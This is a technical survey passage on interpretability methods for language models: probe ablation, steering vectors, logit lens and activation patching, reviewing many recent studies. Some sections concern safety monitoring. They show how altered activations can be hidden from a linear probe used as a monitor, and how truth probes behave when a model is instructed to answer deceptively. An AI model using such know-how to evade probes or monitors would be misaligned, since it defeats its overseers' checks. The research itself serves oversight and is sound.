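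Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, ran this check on ten models. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The two properties were timers that count the sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. For each timer, they removed the plane through the average activations for its three values. Each removal mostly affected its own timer but left some of that timer's signal. Removing the language timer's plane cut a newly trained probe's accuracy on that timer from 89.7% to 42.6%, where chance is 33.3%. This eliminated 84% of the timer's signal above chance, while removing the topic timer's plane eliminated only 1.6%. For the topic timer, removing its own plane eliminated 57% of the signal above chance,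 and removing the language timer's plane eliminated 2.8%.

The two planes also overlap. A probe restricted to the topic plane could decode the language timer at 16.6 points above chance, but deleting that plane barely reduced decoding accuracy because the same information was available elsewhere. So finding information in a subspace doesn't tell us how much information deleting that subspace would remove. These results all concern decoding. Zhang and Marin-Llobet also tested the models' output by pushing activations from one language-timer value toward another, and the continuations showed no consistent effect specific to that timer.

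### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic test of whether a probe's accuracy on a property predicts the model's use of it. They took BERT's last activation for each word, removed one linguistic property with INLP, and passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, because the input included them in this version of the test.

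| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

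Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a signal that a probe can read but the model apparently doesn't use. The probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but removing the phrase-boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the end. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model may not use what a probe can read.

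The positive results vary in strength. Removing grammatical relations did severe damage, but INLP had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as its training does, INLP deleted the whole activation before it had finished removing grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 4.67%, exactly as in the random control, so this result provides no evidence about grammar. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much better, because removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions.

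Elazar and colleagues also tested selectivity by restoring the correct label. They attached a learned vector for it to the damaged activation and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the relations. The retraining may have repaired some of the damage, so the high recoveries are slightly weaker evidence that the removal was selective.

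LEACE would be far less destructive here. With 45 part-of-speech tags, it removes at most 44 directions, compared with INLP's 585.

### The calendar study

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report a much sharper contrast between what a probe can read and what the model uses. They asked language models how many days lie between two dates. Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, answered 42% correctly. A linear probe at layer 1 predicted the sine and cosine of 2πd/365, where d is the day of the year, with an R² of 0.993. This encoding places December 31 next to January 1.

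Removing the probe's subspace at that layer lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 38.9% in that comparison, and removing four-dimensional subspaces found by INLP and LEACE did not lower it. Fadnavis and colleagues then used optimization to find another four-dimensional subspace, and removing it lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average. In three other models, removing subspaces learned by optimization lowered accuracy from 44% to 0%, from 51% to 0% and from 51% to 6%.

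#### The angle between the subspaces

Fadnavis and colleagues also used *principal angles* to measure how far the probe's subspace is from the learned one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspaces. If the rows of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UVᵀ. The average of the angles is the *readout-mediator angle*.

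For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is k/d, so the expected angle is close to

arccos √(k/d)

With d = 2,304, the expected angle between random directions and the learned subspace is 88.3° for k = 2 and 87.6° for k = 4. The measured angles were 88.3° and 87.9°, so the probe's directions are no closer to the subspace than random directions.

But this is weak evidence that the probe reads something the model does not use. In the earlier two-unit network, the directions of a and b are perpendicular even though the units hold the same number. The study's own data also show how little the angle predicts. The four directions along which the activations vary most lie at about 87° from the learned subspace, and so does the LEACE subspace. Removing the high-variance directions cost 18.5 points, while removing the LEACE subspace cost nothing.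 (Angles also depend on the choice of coordinates.)

In Pythia 1.4B, another open-weight model, the date probe already had an R² of 0.956 before training and reached 0.998 by the end. A high score on this probe is therefore almost no evidence about what the model learned to compute, as with the part-of-speech tags in ELMo's untrained layers.

#### A subspace chosen for the damage it does

To interpret the drop to 0%, we need to know how the optimizer chose its subspace, and the paper's descriptions conflict. The main text and pseudocode both describe minimizing the loss on the correct answer after the removal, which would find the subspace whose removal *helps* the model most. The table of notation describes maximizing the loss instead. Only maximizing fits the results, because the removal ruins the answers and the training logs list final losses such as −105.3. The loss is minus the logarithm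 of a probability, so it can't be negative unless its sign was flipped. The paper is also inconsistent about where the removals happen, giving layer 20 in the introduction and layer 1 in the experimental details, while the pseudocode doesn't specify a layer.

So the optimizer apparently searched for the four directions whose removal would do the most damage. (Fadnavis and colleagues call this distributed alignment search, but that name normally refers to learning which subspace to swap between two runs.) Removing directions chosen this way is expected to do damage, so the important question is whether the damage is specific to dates.

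There is some evidence that removing the subspace has a selective effect. Gemma still got every simple sum and counting question right afterward, and its accuracy on a subtraction-like task fell by 10 points. So the removal doesn't disable all of the model's abilities, or stop it from producing numbers in general.

Other results suggest that the removal pushes the network into a state it cannot handle, rather than just deleting a date. None of the answers to the calendar questions began with a number any more. The loss on the correct answer rose by about 69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means that the answer's probability fell to almost zero. Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of only about 12.5 nats. A model that had only lost the date should do no worse than that.

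Fadnavis and colleagues also compared the subspace with the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. At layer 1, the features closest to the learned subspace respond to forms of "to be", especially "is", the word just before the answer. They respond more strongly to "is" in general contexts than in the calendar questions. Fadnavis and colleagues regard these features as the grammatical frame on which the date calculation depends. The features could also signal that an answer is due without encoding a date.

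The random control is not quite fair either, because the learned subspace held about 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for a random one. The amount removed cannot fully explain the effect, since removing 50 autoencoder features took out 58% of the length but lowered the score by only 11.5 points. The effect also depends on wording. Removing the same subspace lowered the score by 36 points on the original type of question and by 9 points on a rephrased type, where the model started at only 17.5%.

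The probe's null result is also limited because, according to the implementation notes, the experiment removed the probe's directions at only one token position, apparently the last one before the answer. Later layers could still have retrieved the dates from the tokens that spell them out. The small loss of 0.6 points therefore shows that the model did not need the probe's directions at that position, but it may well have used date information from elsewhere.

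Fadnavis and colleagues draw a warning for safety monitors from an experiment in which they altered activations. The date according to the learned subspace moved by 71 days, while the probe's error was only 5.7 days. But they had first made the probe's directions perpendicular to that subspace, and they measured the 71 days by matching activations inside it, not from the model's answers. The experiment shows that a change can be hidden from a linear probe, which is true of any probe with fewer directions than the activation has dimensions, but it does not show that the model's calculation moved by 71 days.

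### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe using a known truth direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then broke this direction down with a 16,384-feature sparse autoencoder.

If feature i has direction dᵢ and fires with strength fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

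w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

One ranking sorted the features by |w·dᵢ|, their alignment with the probe. The other used gradients to sort them by how much a small change in fᵢ would move the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, which is a small overlap but more than the 0.61 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case.

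Some of this contrast comes from the selection. The shared features had to rank high for their effect on the output, and the probe-only group excluded such features by design. On statements that had played no part in the ranking, the rates were 12.2% for shared and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the order holds but the gap is modest. Selecting for sensitivity can't be the whole story, though, as a comparison of five sets of 16 features shows:

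| Basis for choosing the features | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading on real inputs | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Deleting the features with the highest sensitivity flipped no more answers than deleting those with the highest alignment. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may not predict the effect of deleting a feature well. A sensitive feature may also barely activate, in which case deleting it has little effect.

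The first row is the most interesting because Tiwari and colleagues chose its features without looking at the model's answers. They fitted a mask to find the few features that best reproduce the probe's reading on actual statements. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing only these features had almost the same effect. So in this case, what the probe reads does affect the model's behaviour. Alignment alone was a poor guide because it ignores whether a feature fires and whether it fires differently on true and false statements. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this, but their title is broader than this result.

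The flips also go mostly in one direction, which makes them harder to interpret. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model honest. Tiwari and colleagues think the removal withdraws evidence for "True". But subtracting a feature that is usually positive also shifts every answer in the same direction, even if the model does not use how the feature varies between statements. Setting the features to their average values instead of zero would help separate these explanations.

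### What a removal can establish

Removing the signal without changing the output shows only that, on the tested inputs, the output did not depend on that part of the activation at that layer and position when everything else was left in place. To conclude that the network does not use the property, the researcher also needs to check that the removal was complete. Newly trained probes, including nonlinear ones, should detect no trace of the property at any position that later layers can read. Even then, the network may normally use the signal, with other components compensating when it is removed.

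If removing a subspace changes the output more than removing random directions of similar number and size, the network depended on something in that subspace. To test selectivity, meaning whether the network depended on the labeled property in particular, researchers can restore only that property, as Elazar and colleagues tried to do, or predict the effects of removal beforehand, as Hu and colleagues recommend. These tests are especially important for a subspace chosen to maximize damage, because the search will favor any fragile part of the network.

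These limits matter when a developer wants to use a probe as a safety monitor. Removing the probe's direction is a *necessity check*, which tests whether the model's behaviour depends on that direction. Good detection doesn't show this dependence. Neither does a change in behaviour after a push along the direction, since a large enough push can work through a direction the model normally ignores. Fadnavis and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers a probe as a safeguard report its angle, its effect compared with random removals, and the random controls themselves. The controls seem more useful than the angle. Gemma's truth direction passes a basic version of the check, with 18.1% of answers flipped against 0.7% for random features, and the calendar probe fails it. A probe that fails can still be a good detector for as long as its signal accompanies the behaviour, but the developer has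 no reason to expect this to last if the model changes.

Passing the check still does not identify the encoding the network uses. In the two-unit network, LEACE would erase x from both a and b, so we could not tell from the change in the output which of them the network uses.

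## Adding a signal to change behaviour

Researchers can also add a signal, rather than remove one, and check whether the output changes as predicted. This method is known as *steering*. If the direction used to detect a behaviour also controlled it, a developer could monitor and correct the behaviour with one vector. Experiments show that the same direction sometimes does both, but not always.

### Making and applying a steering vector

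A common recipe starts with two sets of inputs, such as true and false statements. The researcher averages the activations of each set at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

This vector is the *mean difference*. Another option is to reuse the weights of a trained probe. A third is to freeze the model and optimize v so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely, as *ChainSearch* (2026) does for a synthetic reasoning task. To apply the vector, the researcher replaces the activation h with

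h′ = h + αv

at chosen layers and token positions, where α sets the strength, and lets the rest of the network run.

The mean difference and the probe usually point in different directions, even when they come from the same data. In the earlier two-number example, h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where z is the property (1 or −1) and n is noise. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along h₁. The best probe subtracts h₂ from h₁ to cancel the noise, so it points along (1, −1). For an input with z = −1, adding (2, 0) gives exactly the activation of an input with z = 1 and the same noise. Adding (1, −1) changes the probe's output by the same amount, but it also changes the noise from n to n − 1. If n is normally small, the later layers then receive a value that never occurred in training.

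Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three open-weight models. They built a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. A small λ gives a direction close to the probe, and a large λ gives one close to the mean difference. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until it had the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences.

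The best probes separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. But steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matched texts. If a probe direction fails to steer the model, another direction for the same property may still work.

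### What a successful push establishes

Adding a signal along a direction can show that the direction is able to influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily uses it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit c to the earlier two-unit network, with y = a + c and c equal to zero on every input. Adding 1 to c raises the output by 1, even though c never carries information about x. Comparing c with random directions would not reveal that the network doesn't use c, because c affects the output more than most of them do.

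*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. There are only countably many prompts but a continuum of possible activations, so a steered activation could be extremely close to one that a prompt produces and still not be exactly reachable by any prompt. The paper leaves open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which matters more for interpreting the experiments.

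A stricter test checks whether the steered output matches the output on a real input that has the desired property. Bhardwaj and colleagues define steerability by this match, so an added signal that changed their robot's actions in some other way would not have counted.

### The angle between detection and control

A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the residual stream, so adding a vector in that row's direction raises the token's score.

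*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses such rows to compare detection with control in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. It measures the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

When asked for JSON, a structured data format, this model always wraps it in code-fence marks unless told not to. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the row for the fence from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguishes fenced from clean output, and adding it at layers 20–25 removed the fences on every test query. None of 100 random directions did so. The cosine between the detecting and steering vectors is 1 here because they are the same vector. A separate detector built from average activations was nearly perpendicular to it. The steering effect is also unsurprising, since the vector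 directly raises the brace's score near the end of the network.

The other behaviour was inventing facts. When asked about made-up entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", the model invented an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about made-up ones. Galeone and colleagues report a cosine of 0.12 between the detection and refusal directions, and values from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models.

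These cosines compare two directions computed from the unembedding matrix, not from the probe. Each direction is the average of the rows for one list of words minus the average for another. The detection direction contrasts cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris", and the refusal direction contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". But the lists overlap, since both directions promote "I" and demote "The", though they have opposite signs for "It". If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The consistency across models may therefore reflect the choice of words. A detection direction built from average activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, while the cosine between unrelated directions would typically be within about 0.02 of zero.

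The steering results are more informative than the angles. Adding the mean difference between made-up and real entities increased fabrication, although this direction detects made-up entities perfectly. Adding the word-based detection direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%, so detection and control were not completely separate. Rotating that direction 15° toward refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding made-up entities, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real entities. However, in a pilot with 20 made-up entities, every angle from 0° to 90° gave 80–90% refusals, so the rotation may not have helped.

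Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. When the directions were built independently, the cosine was near chance for format as well. A more useful sign in their data was whether the *steering* direction could also detect the behaviour. The format direction detected it almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of about 0.7. Their data cover only two behaviours, so this is a hypothesis to test on others.

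### Medical errors that steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines errors that a model can avoid. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times, and Liu labeled a wrong response "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers to that question were correct. A probe at the end of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common label. (Liu describes 71.6% as the balanced accuracy in the abstract, but gives the balanced accuracy as 62.3% in the results section.) Separating overthinking errors from correct responses was easier, at 81.5%.

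Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 test questions, using mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of several dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with vectors for particular kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering along a general correctness direction lowered it by 12.1 points. In the conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38–56% of answers, but too few changed to the correct option to reliably improve accuracy.

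Liu's main explanation is that the error signal overlaps with directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of the steering vector lay along a general direction separating correct from incorrect responses. Deleting the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu notes that these results could equally well mean that the direction is itself part of correct reasoning. A small trained network that adjusted the edit to the current activation did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and damaging 104. This suggests that using the same vector for every question was part of the problem.

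A fixed vector will probably fail here for two further reasons. First, the correct option differs between questions, so the vector cannot contain it. At best, the vector could trigger something general, such as more careful checking. Second, a probe for overthinking scored only 54.4% at the end of the prompt (chance was 50%). Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, and it may be a result of the error rather than its cause.

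A signal that is only a consequence of whatever makes an answer wrong can still be a useful warning. Using a correctness probe to choose which 40% of the questions to leave unanswered raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points to 72.3%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure to correct answers. None of its seven methods for turning a readable correctness signal into an intervention consistently improved success on held-out questions, though the evaluations were small.

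### Function vectors and the logit lens

Some experiments report the opposite mismatch, in which a vector steers the model although the answer cannot be read from its activations. They often read activations with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling of the activation. If "Paris" scores near the top at layer 20, the answer is already present there in the form used for the output. The logit lens needs no training, so it cannot learn the task itself. But it can miss information that a trained probe would find, because it only measures the activation along the unembedding rows.

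*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the logit lens with *function vectors*. A function vector is the average final-token activation over prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, minus the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, with eight prompt wordings per task. Applying the vector from each wording to the other seven gave 4,032 pairs. The vectors often transferred well. On the Llama base model, the vector for opposites gave 73.8% accuracy on its own wording and an average of 74.4% on the others. Nadaf then sorted the 72 combinations of task and model by whether steering and the logit lens succeeded. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%. The logit lens counted as successful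 if, at some layer, the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Steering and decoding usually agreed, but in ten cases steering worked and decoding did not. In one of these, naming capitals with the Llama base model, steering reached 88% accuracy and the logit lens 5.6%. Nadaf's explanation is that a function vector carries an instruction rather than an answer. Added at an early layer, it could make later layers look up a capital. As expected under this explanation, the vectors produced unrelated tokens when passed through the unembedding matrix. However, the logit-lens scores came from unsteered prompts without examples, so the model may not have started the task at all.

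Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the generated tokens, usually up to five, while the logit lens was scored only on the expected next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token scores. But after successful steering on capitals, the expected token was in the logit lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time. If that figure includes the last layer, as the unsteered results do, most correct answers must have started later or with a different token from the expected one.

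Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe, with a shuffled-label control like Hewitt and Liang's. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the information was present there in a form that the logit lens missed. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but the test could not show whether the activations held the answer in three of them, which concern the colours of objects. The probe ranked the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, and the control did at least as well because there are so few common colours.

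Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the logit lens predicts the success of steering well in a different setting. Over 24 pairs of possible answers and five models, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. The model could be steered toward a continent, which the lens often read correctly, but hardly at all toward "odd" or "even", which the lens almost never read correctly. These results are compatible with Nadaf's because Billa's vectors push toward one particular answer, so they work best when they align with that answer's row in the unembedding matrix, whereas a function vector can leave later layers to produce the answer. Billa also measured success by the probability of the next token, which the logit lens estimates.

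### Answers read before the written reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a direction that both predicts and changes a model's answer. They gave five instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. At the last token before the chain of thought, they computed the difference between the mean activations for questions the model would go on to answer "yes" and those it would answer "no". This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. The exception was logic puzzles (0.69–0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

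They then added the same vector at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding random perpendicular vectors of the same length. The conference abstract, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports a flip rate of over 50%, but the margin over the random vectors is better evidence, because a model reduced to guessing would flip half its answers on a yes-or-no task. The random vectors approached that rate at high strengths.

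Steered models sometimes changed their reasoning to fit the new answer. For example, one claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the conclusion that followed. This suggests that the vector carries some meaning beyond a preference for one answer token. But an AI judge found that 108 of 200 sampled steered responses with wrong answers combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, so many flips involved generally poor reasoning.

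Cox and colleagues also point out that their pushes continued through the final answer, so the vector may have affected the choice of answer there rather than a decision made before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, the early signal again predicted answers on one task with an AUROC above 0.9, but pushing along it flipped hardly any more answers than the random pushes did.

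### Readability and steering during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of the open Pythia models at eight published checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. A linear probe could read the target property almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward at every size, but the models' own answer scores took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of these scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

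Adding the probe direction had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training point. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. About two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance. The probe could read the representations early in training, but steering along its direction was still unreliable at the end. The results therefore don't show the delay described in Xun's subtitle, which says that representations become readable before they become causal. The early probe scores may also reflect properties that are obvious in the input. A smaller replication on OLMo-2, another open model family, showed the same pattern more weakly.

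*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) gives better evidence of a delay, because steering did eventually work. Steering the CrystalCoder model toward angry responses had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, well after the model had begun to represent anger. The effect then rose sharply.

### Why reading and steering come apart

A probe may read a feature that accompanies the one in use, like unit b in the two-unit network. The information may also not reach the part of the network that produces the answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports that linear probes could recover counts from Qwen3-8B with an R² above 0.99, although the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time when its choices were limited to nine digits. Garcia attributes this to the count directions being nearly perpendicular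 to the unembedding rows for digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. But unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular too.

The repairs are better evidence. Retraining only the nine digit rows raised accuracy to 60.7% in the restricted test but left it at 0% in free generation. Adjusting the attention weights, which control how information moves between token positions, raised free-generation accuracy to 83.1%. The layer-by-layer probes had read the count at the positions of the counted words, but the model answers from the last position, which the count may not have reached in a usable form.

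The added vector can also be too weak or too strong. In Galeone and colleagues' format experiment, it had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and removed every fence above 3.5. For made-up entities, they needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama, and too strong a push made Gemma repeat "Paris". Xun tested several strengths and found a flat response, so the vector is less likely to have been too weak there. In general, a null result at a single strength is weak evidence that a vector has no effect.

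Even at the right strength, adding a fixed vector fails if the signal's effect depends on context. Suppose h = z and the output is y = c·h, where c is 1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. A probe can read z perfectly from h, and the network uses z on every input, but adding 1 to h raises y by 1 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the others, so the average effect is zero. Researchers should therefore look at changes in individual answers as well as the average change.

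A curved encoding causes a similar problem. If a model places the days of the year around a circle, adding a vector that points toward July moves March forward and October backward. No fixed vector moves every date forward by a month. Researchers can avoid this by copying in the activation from an input that has the desired date.

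## Swapping internal states between inputs

Researchers can also run the network on a second input and copy some of the resulting activations into the first run, instead of adding a fixed vector. The copied values come from the network itself, so researchers don't have to choose a strength for the change, and the change can differ between pairs of inputs. Deciding how much of the activation to copy is difficult. Copying all of it shows little about where in the activation a variable is represented, but methods that learn which part to copy can produce effects that the network does not produce on its own.

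### Whole-state patching

*Whole-state patching* replaces an entire activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks. To find where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the *source* sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation at a chosen layer and token position.
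2. Run it on the *base* sentence, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the base sentence again, overwrite the activation at the matching place with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried information about the landmark or its city, and the later layers used it. Researchers can measure the effect more finely with z, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the swap is the rise in z. Researchers can compare this with the *total effect* T, the rise in z when they replace the whole sentence.

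Overwriting the activations at every token position in one layer gives exactly T if the two sentences line up token by token, because the later layers compute the answer only from those activations. Overwriting one position usually gives less. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a short film review ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it") and a negative version that differs in two words. At layer 2 of a small Qwen model, swapping the activation at either word alone moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

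In the earlier two-unit network, a and b both equal x, and the output is y = a. Swapping the whole state (a, b) gives the source's output, which shows that the state carries x to the output but not that the output depends only on a. A researcher has to swap only part of the state to find that out.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this theory as a foundation for interpretability. To apply it, a researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether swapping a part's internal state between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

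A common test case is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes it with "Mary". One possible algorithm determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. Suppose the source sentence is about Anna and Paul, in that order, and repeats Anna. If part of the activation records which position was repeated, copying that part into the Mary sentence should make the model treat the first name as the repeated one and answer "John". This is the wrong answer to both sentences, so the swap tests whether the model uses the copied part as a position rather than as the answer itself. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

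*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which part to swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)·A(h_base) + D·A(h_source))

Here A is an invertible linear map, often a rotation, that gives the activation new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable, and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes those coordinates from the source, keeps the others from the base, and converts the result back. If A is a rotation and the variable has a single direction v of length 1, this becomes

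ĥ = h_base + (v·(h_source − h_base))v

The network's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only A to minimize the average of −log p(c | x, ĥ), where x is the base input and c is the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs. The map must be restricted because an unrestricted one can match almost any algorithm to a network, as a theorem covered later shows.

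Searching in rotated coordinates can find structure that swapping individual neurons would miss. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (equal objects in both pairs, or unequal objects in both), DAS recovered an intuitive symbolic algorithm exactly, although no single neuron held its variables. But DAS optimizes for the desired change in output, so it could also find a direction that produces this change through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

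### The illusion

Swapping along v changes the answer only if v takes different values on the two inputs and the later layers respond to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions: a *disconnected* direction, which changes with the input but does not affect the output, and a *dormant* direction, which would affect the output if it changed but never changes with the input.

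Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), whose output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, so y = x on every input. h₃ carries the signal to the output, h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant. With base x = 1 and source x = 5, swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap doesn't change h₃, the unit that normally carries x to the output. Because v includes both h₁ and h₂, the difference in h₁ between the two inputs also changes h₂, which affects the output.

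Real transformers have many dimensions that make this possible. Each layer contains attention and an MLP, a small network that runs separately at every token position. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They trained another direction in the residual stream at the same layer, then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't. For the residual stream, they defined this split using three attention heads known to copy the right name.

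| What was swapped | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its responsive part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its responsive part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |

A reduction of 100% means the preference disappeared, and a larger one means it reversed. Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Swapping the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned.

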